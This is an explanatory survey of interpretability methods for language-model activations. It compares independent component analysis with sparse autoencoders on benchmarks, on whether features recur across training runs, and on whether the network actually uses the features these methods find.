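Two tests from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE benchmarks, compare ICA with other methods on practical tasks. One of them, sparse probing, measures how much information a few features contain about a category such as world news. It picks the k features whose average activity differs most between articles inside and outside the category, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on those features alone. Liu and Han split each ICA component into a positive and a negative half so that the probe could use each half separately.

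On average across eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and beat principal component analysis and ITDA, another method that avoids training a large dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries, so researchers can use a small part of one on its own. In layer 12 of Gemma, ICA also did better than Matryoshka SAEs restricted to these smaller dictionaries, so the smaller size of the ICA basis does not seem to explain its success on this test.

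The second test, targeted probe perturbation, trains a probe for each category, ablates the N features most associated with one category by setting them to zero, and measures how much each probe's accuracy falls. The score is the fall for the chosen category minus the average fall for the others, so it is higher when the features affect only the chosen category. ICA scored higher than the public SAEs for small and medium N in all three models. At larger N, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes scored higher. With N = 500, the test removes about a third of ICA's 1,536 half-components for GPT-2 Small, so damage to other categories is hard to avoid.

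Chanin tested whether SAEBench scores can be trusted and advises against using targeted probe perturbation at all, partly because its scores are noisy. He evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the layers Liu and Han tested. With N = 10, the score averaged 0.037 with a standard deviation of 0.015. By his formula, two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.059, more than the average score, before either could be called better. The noise was smaller in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, where the score averaged 0.021 with a standard deviation of 0.003.

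A more serious problem is that the score may not measure how well an SAE recovers the true features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so he could calculate how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. The rank correlation between this match and the benchmark score was −0.03 with N = 10 and 0.60 with N = 500. But on Gemma, the scores for N of 50 or more fell during training in all four SAEs he followed, which, taken at face value, would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

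Chanin studied SAEs, not ICA, so his results do not show that ICA's lead is wrong. The lead appears in three models, so noise alone is unlikely to explain it. But it is weak evidence that ICA's features are better, because the score barely tracks feature quality at small N, where ICA does best.

The lead may also have a simpler explanation in dictionary size. A large dictionary can split one category among many narrow features, so zeroing ten of them removes less than zeroing ten broad components. Matryoshka SAEs with small dictionaries would have tested this explanation, but Liu and Han included them only in sparse probing. They cite Chanin's audit and treat the ablation result as one diagnostic among several.

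The sparse-probing result is more reliable. On the artificial data, this score had rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with the quality of the learned directions when the tasks involved features the SAEs could be expected to learn. Repeated runs also agreed closely. But the baseline is high, since Chanin's random SAE reached 0.744 accuracy with five features, compared with 0.858 for the trained one.

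Shuffling the trained SAE's decoder directions left its sparse-probing accuracy at 0.857, because the probe uses only how active the features are. Sparse probing therefore supports ICA's reading directions but provides no evidence about its writing directions. Neither benchmark shows that the network itself uses the components.

### Overlap with sparse autoencoders

If ICA and SAEs recover some of the same features, their writing directions should coincide. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the public SAE direction in the same layer with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign. They give the lowest, middle and highest values among the labelled components of each model:

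| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

In 768 dimensions, a random direction has a similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest of tens of thousands of other random directions. The typical GPT-2 component is therefore much closer to an SAE direction than a random direction would be, but even the best match is far from exact. The overlap stayed moderate at all depths.

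An ICA component and its nearest SAE feature can behave similarly even when their directions are only moderately similar. The SAE direction nearest to the "after" component has a similarity of 0.44 with it, yet that feature was the most active SAE feature on the token where the component scored highest. For the components with the lowest similarity in each model, the nearest SAE feature was inactive on the component's highest-scoring token.

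The two methods also differ in how activity spreads over a sentence. In one example about a visit to a bank, most SAE features were active on one token or a short span, while an ICA component labelled "financial" rose at "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". This difference is consistent with the sparsity constraint in SAE training, which ICA lacks. The comparison rests on a few example sentences, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

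Agreement between ICA and SAEs can help correct labels. The Gemma component "female-centred narrative" has a similarity of 0.73 with an SAE feature that a public database labels "positive affirmations and encouragement". That feature's activity was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's interests, 77.0 when the sentence was about a man, and 40.8 on a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games. All three sentences are about equally positive, so the database label is at best incomplete.

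### Later work

No independent group appears to have repeated the study as of early December 2026. Liu has released more fits, including one for the larger Qwen 3.5 9B and one for Qwen 3.5 2B on chat data. The Liu and Han project site also has a tutorial for one layer of a model with 27 billion parameters. These fits extend the method to more models and texts, but they do not include the missing controls.

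## Do the same features come back in another run?

Even where a uniqueness theorem applies, two runs can return different directions.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that an SAE trained on all the data and one trained on a random fraction learn dictionaries that converge, up to order, as the data grow. The proof requires that both SAEs minimise the same objective and that the loss on each sample approaches the loss on unlimited data. It also requires that training comes ever closer to the lowest loss and that all solutions with the lowest loss contain the same directions. Identifiability theorems establish only this last condition.

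A search can get stuck at a mixture of sources, as in Forré's example, or converge to a maximum that exists only in its sample. The dictionary may also be the wrong size. If the activations contain 10,000 features and the dictionary has 4,000 entries, every solution has to omit or merge some features, and different choices may score nearly the same on the objective.

Even if one run converges, a second may converge to different directions. Runs on the same tokens can also agree on a direction that reflects only noise, because they may all reach the same chance maximum of the objective. Restarting on the same tokens therefore tests only the algorithm, and new tokens are needed to test whether a direction depends on the sample.

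### Matching the directions of two runs

ICA components and SAE entries come in arbitrary order, so a comparison has to begin by pairing them up. Suppose runs A and B each return three directions, with these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule pairs each direction in A with the most similar one in B. If a similarity of 0.7 or more counts as a match, A1 and A2 both match B1. A one-to-one assignment uses each direction only once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the highest total similarity, which here pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.07. Two of the three pairs reach 0.7, so 67% of the directions count as shared. The algorithm also pairs A3 with B3 even though they are 66 degrees apart. An exclusive matching keeps only pairs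 in which neither direction has another candidate at 0.7 or above. No pair here qualifies, because A2 matches both B1 and B2, and B1 matches both A1 and A2.

In 768 dimensions, the best match among tens of thousands of random directions has a similarity of only about 0.15, so reaching the usual threshold of 0.7 by chance is practically impossible. But two directions that reach it can still be different, since 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 45.6 degrees. For example, if one run returns two perpendicular sources and another returns their two 45-degree mixtures, every source has a similarity of 0.707 with every mixture, and the runs count as agreeing completely.

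Chance agreement is much higher when one direction dominates the variance. Suppose one direction carries half of the variance in 768 dimensions, the rest is spread evenly, and two ICA runs fail, each returning a random rotation of the whitened data. More than a quarter of the writing directions from one run would then have a match of at least 0.7 in the other, because many of them lean towards the dominant direction. Correlating the components' scores avoids this problem, since it is the same as comparing directions after whitening.

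### Repeating ICA

Brain researchers have long had tools for checking whether ICA components recur. *Icasso* (Himberg and Hyvärinen, 2003) describes software that runs FastICA many times with new starting points, resampled data or both. It computes the absolute correlation between the scores of every pair of components across all runs, then clusters similar components. A component that returns in nearly every run forms a tight cluster. A cluster's quality index is the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to all other components, so it is close to 1 for an ideal cluster. The most central member can serve as the final estimate.

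Himberg and Hyvärinen tried the software on a two-minute magnetic recording of brain activity, reduced to 20 dimensions. In 15 runs from random starts, the two most reliable clusters came from eye movements and the third from the heartbeat. The fourth had no known explanation, but it also appeared under other settings. Two components caused by biting were less stable, especially when log-cosh replaced kurtosis as the contrast.

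Tight clusters don't show how much similarity chance alone would produce. *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, 2013) extends an earlier significance test by Hyvärinen for components that recur across datasets, with ICA run separately on each dataset. The null hypothesis includes the possibility that whitening worked but ICA returned a random rotation. In n dimensions, the squared similarity of two such random directions follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 1)/2, which has a mean of 1/n. Neighbouring points in brain maps resemble each other, so the maps have fewer independent dimensions, and the test estimates an effective n from the data. It also corrects for the number of comparisons.

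A similarity can be statistically significant and still be low. Comparing 768 components from each of two text samples gives 589,824 pairs. Even after correcting for all of them, a similarity of about 0.19 would be significant at the 5% level, although the two directions would be 79 degrees apart. A significant result can therefore show that two components have something in common without showing that they are the same.

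Even with the same method, the share of components that recur depends on how many the researcher asks for. In resting brain scans of ten people, the test placed 31% of components in clusters that spanned several people with 48 components per person, and 49% with 75.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed that set the starting weights. They matched the encoder directions of the two SAEs one-to-one, and separately matched the decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

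Only 42% of the entries were shared. SAEs with about 131,000 entries, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Because the data were identical, sampling differences cannot explain the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the many local optima of the SAE loss. Larger dictionaries and more active entries per token lowered the overlap between runs, while longer training raised it. SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did. The most frequently active entries tended to reappear with every seed, and the rarest tended not to reappear with any. For the entries in between, frequency was a poor predictor of whether they would reappear.

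A feature can have a clear meaning even if it doesn't come back in another run. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic label scored 0.87 out of 1, but its match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each SAE entry recurred across runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream and looked for similar decoder directions in the other runs. About 52% of entries were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Training on up to ten billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. At similar sparsity, an SAE with a ReLU and an L1 penalty had 81% stable entries and almost no unstable ones, but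 it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

The unstable directions change from run to run but lie in nearly the same lower-dimensional subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial features in 32 dimensions, giving 80 features general directions and placing another 20 in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the directions they learned for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. SAEs can recover the plane but learn different directions within it in each run, as with the days of the week on a circle.

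They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of features that recurred across runs fell sharply, but automatic labels could still score highly. Checking for recurrence therefore exposed a failure that the label scores did not show.

SAEs also need more training data to agree on features than to reconstruct activations well. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With five million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of dictionary entries, but only 2% also had both similarities above 0.7. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. In two of the three printed example pairs, the matched entries have the same index in both dictionaries, so the runs probably started from the same weights. Runs with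 different seeds might agree less.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such variation is compatible with a single true set of features, which they call atoms. They assume that the representation of every input x is

f(x) = Az(x),

where A has M columns of length 1, and z(x) has no negative entries and at most K non-zero ones. They also assume that ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every v with at most 2K non-zero entries. As in Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem, two different codes with at most K features then never give the same representation.

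Hillar and Sommer compare dictionaries with a fixed size and sparsity, while Peng and colleagues let both vary. Suppose that every combination of K atoms occurs, with sufficiently varied strengths. Then any dictionary of this kind that describes all inputs exactly must use at least K features for some inputs. If it has fewer entries than the atomic dictionary, it must use at least 2K for some inputs. If it has the same number of entries and never uses more than K, it is identical to the atomic dictionary, except possibly for the order of its entries. AI proved the final versions of the theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

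Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a vocabulary. A single word for "tree beside a sidewalk" saves effort as long as the two always appear together. But to describe a tree on its own, the speaker needs a second word that removes the sidewalk. If "tree" and "sidewalk" are separate words, describing the tree takes only one.

A real SAE reconstructs its inputs only approximately and probably has fewer entries than there are atoms. A second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. The theorem guarantees that a nearly optimal dictionary with m entries and the right sparsity recovers every atom with

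pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M. Among other conditions, each atom must sometimes occur without any given other atom. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries recover a growing set of the commonest atoms.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequencies fall in proportion to 1/i², T(m) falls in proportion to 1/m, and the theorem covers on the order of √m atoms. For a dictionary with 4,096 entries, that is 64 times an unknown constant. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms.

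Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on 90 million texts. A feature in the 4,096-entry SAE counted as persistent if it had a one-to-one match in each of the five larger SAEs. They also compared 16,384-entry SAEs trained on different texts, such as Wikipedia-based and other datasets. All comparisons in the table use a threshold of 0.7.

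| Comparison | Share matched |
|---|---|
| 4,096 entries against all larger sizes, by direction | 72.6% (Gemini), 69.4% (Nemotron) |
| 4,096 entries against all larger sizes, by correlation of activity | 59.7% (Gemini), 66.4% (Nemotron) |
| SAEs trained on different texts, by direction | 26% to 59% |
| Principal components from different texts, by direction | At most 15%, median 1% |

The low figures for principal components are good evidence that similarity between the training texts does not explain the agreement between SAEs. Exclusive matching lowered the range for SAEs only slightly, to between 25% and 57%, so ambiguous pairs do not explain the agreement either. More common features were also more likely to match, as the theory predicts.

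The theory also predicts that large dictionaries contain both parent and child features, such as "starts with a" and "starts with ab". In the smallest Gemini SAE, one entry responded to 96% of the "ab" examples and to most other examples starting with "a". With 2,048 entries, the "a" entry responded to only 24% of the "ab" examples, because another entry combined "a" with "ab". With 131,072 entries, the figure was back up to 95%. Across prefixes, the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more entries per text, so an overly tight sparsity limit may have caused it.

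The example also shows a weakness of matching by direction. The "a" directions in the 2,048-entry and 131,072-entry dictionaries have a similarity of about 0.92, so they count as a match, but the two entries respond differently to most of the "ab" examples.

### How both findings can hold

The 70% persistence in Peng and colleagues' tests and the 30% overlap in Paulo and Belrose's are shares of dictionaries of different sizes. About 2,970 of the 4,096 directions in the small Gemini dictionary persist, but they could fill only 2.3% of a dictionary with 131,072 entries. Paulo and Belrose compare two large dictionaries, so their overlap figure also covers the many rarer features. If two dictionaries of that size share 30% of their entries, the roughly 39,000 shared entries could easily include all the common features of a small dictionary.

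The recovery principle guarantees recovery of only the common atoms, so the rarer ones may vary with the seed. This fits the lower overlap that Paulo and Belrose found in larger dictionaries. The 26% to 59% agreement across training texts is also close to their results across seeds, although the models and matching rules differ.

These results don't prove that atoms exist. A representation without a true list of features could still have some strong, common directions that every SAE finds because they reduce the loss most. Peng and colleagues tested embedding models, which produce one vector per text, and left residual streams to future work.

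### Training the network again

Another run can also mean training the network itself again. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that are both often called "identifiability". A representation is statistically identifiable if all optimal training runs produce the same one, up to a simple transformation and a small error. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden variables that generated the data.

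They prove that if the network's final outputs are the same in every run and the later layers roughly preserve small distances, an intermediate layer is also nearly the same in every run, up to a rotation, reflection and shift. If the representation is not Gaussian, whitening followed by linear ICA can then remove the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the axes undetermined.

In practice, ICA removes part of the rotation between separately trained models. Nelson and colleagues compared two Pythia-160M models by the average distance between their representations of the same inputs, relative to the overall spread. The distance was 0.219 after the best reordering of the axes and 0.150 after the best rotation, which they fitted using pairs of matching activations. ICA, which finds each model's axes without such pairs, reached 0.202, a quarter of the improvement from the best reordering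 to the best rotation. Over four pairs of models, including image models, ICA achieved between 25% and 59% of that improvement. Some axes seem to recur between separately trained language models, but ICA left most of the rotation between the two Pythia models unresolved.

Testing structural identifiability requires knowing the hidden variables. Nelson and colleagues used four image datasets with known factors and applied ICA to the representations of ordinary autoencoders. A score for how cleanly each axis encodes a single factor rose from 0.39 to 0.65. For language models, we don't have a list of the true factors to check against.

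### Artefacts recur too

A direction can recur for reasons unrelated to what a researcher wants to study. In Himberg and Hyvärinen's recording, a component that came from a digital watch was more reliable than 13 of the 20 components. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar warn that artefacts can form consistent clusters and that their test does not favour brain activity over artefacts.

In language models, extreme activations can also make a component recur. If the first token of every context has a massive activation, the resulting component will return from new starting points, on new text and in dictionaries of different sizes. Ghosh and colleagues kept many such matches out of their figures by removing the special token that begins each text and any activations more than ten times the reference length. Without that step, an outlier dimension that varies strongly between tokens could be among the most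 reproducible directions in the model. It might return even after the network is retrained, perhaps at another coordinate, because standard training tends to produce such outliers.

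## Does the network use the features that are found?

A direction that comes back in every run reflects a stable pattern in the activations, but the activations of a single layer cannot show that the network uses it. The identifiability theorems concern the distribution of activations at one layer, which depends on the text and on the layers up to that point. Whether the network uses a direction depends on the layers that follow. If we replaced all the later layers with others that ignore the direction, the activations would not change, and ICA or an SAE would return the same directions.

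### A unique direction with no effect

Take the earlier example with two independent sources, written along a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose each is active on 1% of tokens with Gaussian strength, and the first is active only inside legal citations. Suppose also that the rest of the network depends only on the second coordinate of the activation, so that its output is

y = h₂ = 0.8s₂.

Both sources have an excess kurtosis of 297, and by Comon's theorem their directions are unique. With enough data, ICA finds the first source in every run. Its top-scoring tokens all come from citations, so a researcher would label it correctly, and the label would remain accurate on new text. But the second entry of a₁ is zero, so adding any multiple of a₁ to the activation doesn't change y. The network therefore doesn't use the information about citations, even though the activation contains it.

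### Features of the activations and features of the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Bushnaq and co-authors argue that such mismatches are likely to be common. They distinguish features of the activations, which help explain a layer's statistics, from features of the model, which the network uses in its computations.

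One argument is that text contains far more statistical structure than a finite network can learn to use. For example, a network might take two numbers and treat them as unrelated, although every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The curve will show up in the activations even though nothing in the network depends on it.

A method can also divide the right information in the wrong way. Suppose the inputs are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four entries will learn one entry per combination, because one active entry per object is sparser than two. A kurtosis search can make a similar mistake, because it favours mixtures when two features of fixed strength always occur together, as colour and shape do here. The activations would look the same if the later layers read the combinations instead.

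Computation also leaves by-products, which are directions in a layer's activations that the next layer doesn't use. For example, suppose one neuron outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and the next layer adds the two to get |x|. The difference between the two neurons is x, which is easy to label, but the next layer doesn't use it. Bushnaq and co-authors describe ten neurons that together approximate x², which leaves nine directions unused. They expect such by-products to look interpretable in a large layer, because the by-products respond to much the same inputs as the quantities the network uses.

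Several readers commented that these examples do not justify the post's title. One pointed out that a layer's activations contain everything the network needs for its prediction, which makes them a good place to start. Another argued that "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so a researcher who traces the effects of both also learns the effect of "red". A third suggested searching for features first, then using interventions to separate features of the model from features of the data.

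The authors answered that the second defence would also justify using the raw coordinates, which represent the activations perfectly. They argued that if finding the right features requires the later computation, then analysing activations in isolation has not worked. They prefer methods that also use other layers, gradients or weights, though they doubt that current versions solve the problem. They agree that their argument is not conclusive. It shows that a search within one layer can return features the network does not use, but not how often this happens.

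*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the features a model uses need not form a basis or dictionary for its activations. If so, a dictionary could reconstruct the activations perfectly and still not contain those features.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

If a method gives similar results on trained and untrained networks, those results cannot be evidence of learned computation. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three untrained versions of them. In the first version, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. The second was the same but kept the trained token embeddings, and the third was the model's initial state before training. As a control, they gave the trained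 model a new random vector for every token, so that a word had no consistent embedding.

They scored automatic labels for 100 entries from each SAE by how well a language model could use them to judge whether marked tokens had activated the entry. A score of 0.5 is chance. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In smaller models, the untrained versions scored relatively low.

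The ICA model helps to explain why random weights do so little damage. If the input to a layer is x = As, multiplying it by a random matrix M gives

Mx = (MA)s.

The sources and their kurtosis are the same, and only their writing directions have changed. If MA is invertible, Comon's theorem applies to the output of the random layer just as it does to the input. Heap and colleagues make the same argument for superposition. In their experiments, random nonlinear two-layer networks also produced outputs that SAEs could reconstruct sparsely.

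The entries did differ in complexity, which Heap and colleagues measured by how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, but it was lower and did not increase in the untrained versions. Only trained models had entries that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well, a difference that the average score did not show.

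Their examples also show that a fluent label can mean little. In a fully randomised network, the top passages for one entry mentioned Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, so the entry apparently responded to the token "Stark", but its automatic label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. In another untrained network, an entry for the token "trainers" had a label about people who train others, although one of its top passages advertised shoes.

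The top-scoring passages also come from one extreme of the score's distribution, so they reveal little about moderate values. Even an accurate label describes only when a direction is active, not whether the network uses it. The tests with new sentences in *ICA Lens* support many of its labels, but a component for a single word such as "after" could largely reflect the token embedding. Running ICA on an untrained network would be a useful control for this.

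Heap and colleagues conclude that average label scores are useful but insufficient, and they recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones. They do not claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models, and they cite two earlier studies, on one-layer transformers and on chess models, in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones.

### What an intervention can show

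To test whether the network uses a component, one changes the activation and runs the remaining layers. If sᵢ is the component's score and aᵢ its writing direction, the usual interventions have the form

h′ = h + δaᵢ.

Ablation replaces the score sᵢ with its average m, which changes the score by δ = m − sᵢ. Steering adds a fixed amount t, and swapping replaces the score with one from another text. When δ is small, the output y changes by about δ(∇y·aᵢ), where ∇y is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. In the citation example, the gradient is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to a₁, so the effect is zero.

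Ablation is the most direct test, because it shows whether the output depends on the values the component takes in real text. The effect should be measured on tokens where the component is active, because averaging over all tokens can hide it. If removing a component raises the loss by 0.5 on 1% of tokens, the average loss rises by only 0.005. Even on active tokens, finding no effect does not prove that the network ignores the component, since another part of the network may do the same job. An effect can also be misleading if the replacement value never occurs in normal use, as in the experiments that set outlier dimensions to zero.

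Steering shows that the network can respond to a direction, but not that it normally does. It is also a poor test of whether the direction exactly matches the feature the network uses. Suppose that feature lies along f, and a researcher steers along a unit vector whose cosine similarity with f is only 0.6. Adding t times that vector still moves the activation by 0.6t along f, and a larger t makes up for the difference.

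Adding a source's reading direction instead of its writing direction can also mislead, because it changes other sources too. In the citation example, adding the reading direction would lower y by 0.6 through the second source alone, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network uses citations.

For these reasons a good test includes controls, such as applying changes of the same size along random directions and checking that behaviour that should be unrelated stays the same. RAVEL, a benchmark for such edits, starts from facts about an entity, such as that Paris is in France and its people speak French. It then replaces values of SAE entries with those from another entity, such as Tokyo. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves the language French. The score averages how well the edit changes the target and how well it leaves everything else unchanged.

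### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They fixed either the decoder or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, the "soft-frozen" SAE, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 of 73,728 entries active per token. The probing column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single entry.

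| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic labels scored 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the fully trained one, where chance is 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They are criticizing the metrics, not SAEs in general.

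The conclusion holds for labels and probing, where even crude baselines came close, consistent with the high scores of Chanin's random SAE. The baselines came close partly because both tests depend on when an entry is active. The encoder determines this, and two of the three baselines have a fully trained encoder.

The result for causal editing is less clear. At a similarity of 0.8, each soft-frozen direction can still include a learned part of length 0.6, and steering along a direction with a similarity of 0.6 to a feature can work well. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore not a truly random baseline. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a learned part of length 0.31, its RAVEL score fell to 0.68.

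An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it fails completely on the target and leaves everything else alone. The fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline and the one with a frozen decoder only 0.05 above it, so learned directions did make a difference in this layer. In layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, all versions scored between 0.48 and 0.53. These scores may be close only because none of the edits worked well.

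Across all layers and models, fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the frozen random baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, though the differences were often small.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

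### Used features that are dense

Objectives that favour rare, strong values can also miss features that the network uses, especially those that are active much of the time. For example, a direction that records a token's position in the context has evenly spread scores, with an excess kurtosis of −1.2. The excess kurtosis is only 7 for a feature that is active on 30% of tokens with Gaussian strength, and zero for an on–off feature that is on for 21% of tokens.

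In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE entries that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Researchers had suspected that these entries were side effects of SAE training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense entries from the activations of layer 25, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense entries. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense entries did not have this effect.

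The dense entries therefore reflect something in the activations, but the experiment does not show that the network uses it. Many of them form pairs with nearly opposite directions, because SAE entries cannot be negative and a signal that can be positive or negative needs two entries.

Better evidence that the network uses these features comes from directions that the final output matrix maps to nearly zero. These accounted for 40% of the dense entries in layer 25, and the tokens that activate them have no obvious pattern. Sun and colleagues found that ablating some of them changed the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty, much more than ablating 50 randomly chosen entries did.

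The effect comes largely from normalisation, which rescales the activation before the output matrix reads it. Suppose the part of the activation that the output matrix reads has length 3. Adding a perpendicular part of length 4 raises the total length to 5, so after normalisation the first part is 60% as large as it would have been. If the model is choosing between two tokens whose logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) differ by 5, the difference shrinks to 3, and the preferred token's probability falls from 99.3% to 95.3%. When Sun and colleagues held the normalisation factor fixed, the effect of the ablation shrank substantially.

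This finding is relevant to the nearly Gaussian components in *ICA Lens*, most of which had no clear label. A direction can have no recognisable pattern of tokens and still control how confident the model is. It can also affect the output even though the output matrix maps it to almost nothing, so checking the next layer's weights is not enough to tell whether the network uses it.

Some dense directions seem to have no fixed meaning. Sun and colleagues found pairs of entries in the middle layers that followed particular topics within one text, such as healthcare and a press conference, but different topics in other texts. They steered the model towards one entry of a pair and had a language model judge which entry's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs where steering worked best, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53% to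 80% when they came from other texts. If the directions store whatever topic is current, a single label based on top passages from many texts would not describe what they do.

The evidence for some other types of dense entry is weaker. Sun and colleagues identified position entries by correlation, which does not show that the network uses them. Their categories cover less than half of the dense entries, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy blends of sparse features. Because dense entries are often active together, an SAE may also find the right subspace without finding the individual directions.

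### When the dictionary is too sparse

Sparsity can also distort the features an SAE finds. Researchers usually choose L0, the average number of active entries per token, as a compromise between simplicity and reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Sparse but Wrong* that if L0 is lower than the true number of active features, the best reconstruction comes from wrong directions.

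Suppose one feature occurs on 30% of the tokens that contain another and on 10% of those that do not. Both are on–off features with strength 1, along perpendicular directions f₂ and f₁. If the sparsity limit leaves no room for the entry that represents f₂, the direction with the lowest squared error for the first entry is

f₁ + 0.2f₂,

because the second feature is 20 percentage points more common when the first is present. If it occurred on only 2% of the tokens with the first feature, the best direction would be f₁ − 0.08f₂. An entry for French poetry might in this way acquire a small negative amount of "Harry Potter", to use Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example.

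They tested this with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, about 11 of them active at a time. An SAE limited to five active entries learned mixed directions and had an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many entries stayed correct.

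The mistake can persist after L0 is corrected. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began training with L0 too low and raised it to the true value, many entries remained wrong. Starting with L0 too high and lowering it gave the correct features.

The true L0 is unknown for real models, so the evidence is indirect. In SAEs with 32,768 entries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200, while many public SAEs have values below 100. Another proposed measure is the similarity between decoder directions, which mixing tends to raise. On artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma it was low over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one.

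Mixed directions make interventions harder to interpret. Steering along f₁ + 0.2f₂ changes both features, and a real dictionary entry may contain small amounts of many more. The network may then receive combinations of features that never occur in text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is one reason steering with SAEs often disappoints.

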